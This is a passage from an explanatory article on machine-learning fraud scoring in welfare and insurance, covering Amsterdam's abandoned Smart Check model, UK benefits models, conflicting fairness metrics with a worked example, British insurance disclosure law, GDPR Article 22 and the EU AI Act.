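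The developers trained the model on past investigations. In testing, it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, although nationality was not one of its inputs. The developers then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less until the gap nearly disappeared on the old data.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, the reverse of its earlier bias. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the project later that year and went back to the caseworkers.

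The trial was small, so some of the reversal may have been chance. But a correction that balances old investigations can easily fail on new applicants, because caseworkers chose which old cases to investigate. Insurers have the same problem with biased labels. If the city had relied on its test on old data, it would have put the model into full use believing it was fair.

Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients and their advocates objected to the model regardless of its test results. They doubted that enough applicants cheated to justify scoring everyone for suspicion. No fairness test can settle that objection, because whether to score people at all depends on how much fraud there is and how a wrong flag affects the person who gets it.

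### The British benefits department's own analysis

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine learning model to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An internal analysis from February 2024 found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Guardian made the analysis public that December, using documents obtained by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The department redacted details that would show which groups the model flagged too often, and the analysis did not cover race, sex or religion.

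The department saw no immediate concern about unfair treatment because a member of staff makes the final decision. A proper review of the file protects applicants from a wrongful refusal but not from the delay, and people ask for an advance because they can't wait for their first payment.

Another of the department's models flagged housing benefit claims for review. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained figures in 2024 showing that about two-thirds of the claims the model rated high-risk were correct, and that reviews had checked more than 200,000 people who were receiving the right amount. Many insurers would be pleased with a hit rate of one in three, since an audit paid for itself at 22% in the European insurer's case. Whether that rate was acceptable here depends on how much of a burden each review placed on the claimant, which the figures don't measure.

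### Why fairness tests conflict

Amsterdam and the British department compared how a model treated different groups, but there are several ways to do this and they can give opposite answers. An insurer might want the same false referral rate, hit rate or audit rate in every group. If fraud is more common in one group, the insurer usually can't have all three.

In a hypothetical case, an insurer scores two groups of 1,000 claims each. Group A has 100 false claims and group B has 40. The score ranks claims equally well in both groups. The insurer sets a cutoff for group A that catches 60 of the false claims and refers 45 of the 900 honest ones. The table shows that result and three possible cutoffs for group B.

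| Cutoff | Claims audited | False claims caught | Honest claims audited | Hit rate | False referral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 105 | 60 | 45 | 57% | 5% |
| Group B, same false referral rate as A | 72 | 24 | 48 | 33% | 5% |
| Group B, same hit rate as A | 28 | 16 | 12 | 57% | 1.25% |
| Group B, same audit rate as A | 105 | 28 | 77 | 27% | 8% |

If the insurer equalizes the false referral rate, honest people in both groups have a 1-in-20 chance of being audited, but audits in group B find fraud much less often. If it equalizes the hit rate, an honest person in group A is four times as likely to be audited as one in group B. If it equalizes the audit rate, honest people in group B are more likely to be audited than those in group A.

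Better software doesn't remove the conflict unless it is perfect. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that a group's false referral rate equals its odds of fraud times the odds that an audit finds nothing times the detection rate. For group A that is (100/900) × (45/60) × 0.6, or 5%. If two groups have different odds of fraud but the same hit rate and detection rate, their false referral rates must differ. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result in 2016.

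When fraud is rare, equalizing both the audit rate and the hit rate would make the false referral rates nearly equal too. For example, the insurer could audit 40 claims in each group and find 20 false ones in each. But it would catch half of the fraud in group B and only a fifth in group A, and it would have to deliberately use its score less well in one group. A lottery gives everyone the same audit rate and false referral rate, but its hit rate is 10% in one group and 4% in the other.

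The false referral rate is the closest match to unfair burden because it measures what happens to honest people, but it is also the hardest to measure. An insurer learns its hit rate from the claims it audits, but to know its false referral rate it has to know how many of the other claims were honest. It can get this number from the same small random sample of audits that corrects biased labels, as long as the sample includes enough people from each group. The insurer also needs to know each person's group, and many insurers don't record race or disability.

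Even when false referral rates are equal, one group can be worse off because its audits take longer. Some gaps also come from choices unrelated to fraud rates. Research by Daniel Ho of Stanford and others, described in Bloomberg Law, found that the US tax agency was three to five times as likely to audit Black taxpayers as others in some situations, such as when they claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers. The agency confirmed the disparity in 2023. Ho points out that different modelling choices can produce larger or smaller gaps from the same training data. For an insurer, one such choice is whether to rank claims by the chance of any false statement or by the money at stake. Ranking by the chance of any false statement tends to send investigators after many small errors by people with complicated circumstances.

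### Careless answers in British law

Michigan's system punished errors as fraud. British consumer insurance law makes that much harder for statements in an application. Under the Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, a customer has to take reasonable care not to misrepresent the facts, and if she fails to, the insurer's remedy depends on whether she was careless or acted deliberately or recklessly.

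If an applicant took reasonable care and was still wrong, the insurer has to pay in full. If she was careless, the insurer may do only what it would have done had it known the truth. Suppose a driver carelessly guesses that she will drive 6,000 miles and drives 9,000. If the insurer charged her £500 and would have charged £550, it pays 500/550 of her claim, so she receives £1,727 for a £1,900 repair. If it would never have insured her, it can refuse the claim but has to return her premium. The insurer can refuse every claim and, in most cases, keep the premium only if she misled it deliberately or recklessly.

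The insurer has to prove that a false statement was deliberate or reckless. The law presumes that a customer knew a fact mattered if the insurer asked a clear and specific question about it, so a vague form weakens the insurer's case. Software could apply the proportionate remedy automatically, because it can recalculate the premium with the correct mileage in seconds. Telling a guess from a lie is harder to automate, and an insurer whose software treated false statements as deliberate by default would wrongly shift the burden of proof to the customer.

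The Act covers applications, so someone who lies in a claim still risks losing all of it under the forfeiture rule. Since 2017, British insurers have also had to pay valid claims within a reasonable time, including a reasonable time to investigate, and customers can sue for losses that unreasonable delay causes. If Huskey had lived in Britain, she might have been able to sue for the water damage that she says spread through her kitchen while she waited.

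### Explanations and human review

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law permits them or if the person has explicitly agreed. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human look at it.

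In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can count as an automated decision if the lender that receives it draws strongly on it. Companies had argued that a score was only advice. The court's reasoning could also apply to a fraud score that in practice determines whether a claim is stopped. An insurer can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a clerk approve every referral without reading it.

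People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic of the decision. In a 2025 case about an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract, the court held that the company has to explain in understandable terms how it used her data to reach the result, and that sending a mathematical formula is not enough. Saying how a different answer would have changed the outcome may be useful. A company can ask a court or regulator to weigh its trade secrets against this right, but it can't just refuse to explain.

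A full explanation of a fraud check shows fraudsters which flags to avoid, and the law may sometimes allow an insurer to limit it. An insurer can often avoid the problem by explaining the discrepancy instead of the score. If an honest customer learns that her invoice is dated before the accident, she can get the garage to correct a typing error, which she couldn't do if she were told only that her claim scored 87. Many of the people Michigan and Australia accused didn't learn in time what they had to disprove.

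When Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in 2025, it kept the safeguards but let companies automate more kinds of decisions, except those that use sensitive data such as health records.

### Fraud detection under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that public bodies use to decide who gets welfare benefits, so a system like Smart Check would probably qualify. The high-risk list also includes credit scoring for individuals, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not motor or home insurance. The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from the credit-scoring category, and its high-risk biometric category excludes selfie checks that only confirm identity.

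Most of the EU AI Act therefore does not apply to an insurer's motor fraud score, although a wrong score can delay a claimant's payment for months. The same company's life insurance pricing model will need risk management, suitable training data, logs and human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for such systems.

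The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, including one on predicting from a person's profile alone that she will commit a crime. Ordinary claims scoring probably falls outside that ban because it also uses facts about the claim, but a score built only from a customer's age, address and family would come closer to being banned. Since August 2026, companies have also had to make clear to customers when they are talking to a machine. That rule affects deterrence as well as honesty towards customers, because people in several of the experiments lied more when no human received the report.

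Rules for American insurers vary by state. Colorado law prohibits algorithmic discrimination in insurance. Bailey reports in *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* that twelve states are trying out a common tool for examining how insurers manage AI. The state regulators' association planned to adopt the tool in November 2026. In the association's survey of health insurers, 92% used AI or planned to, and nearly a third did not regularly test their models for bias.
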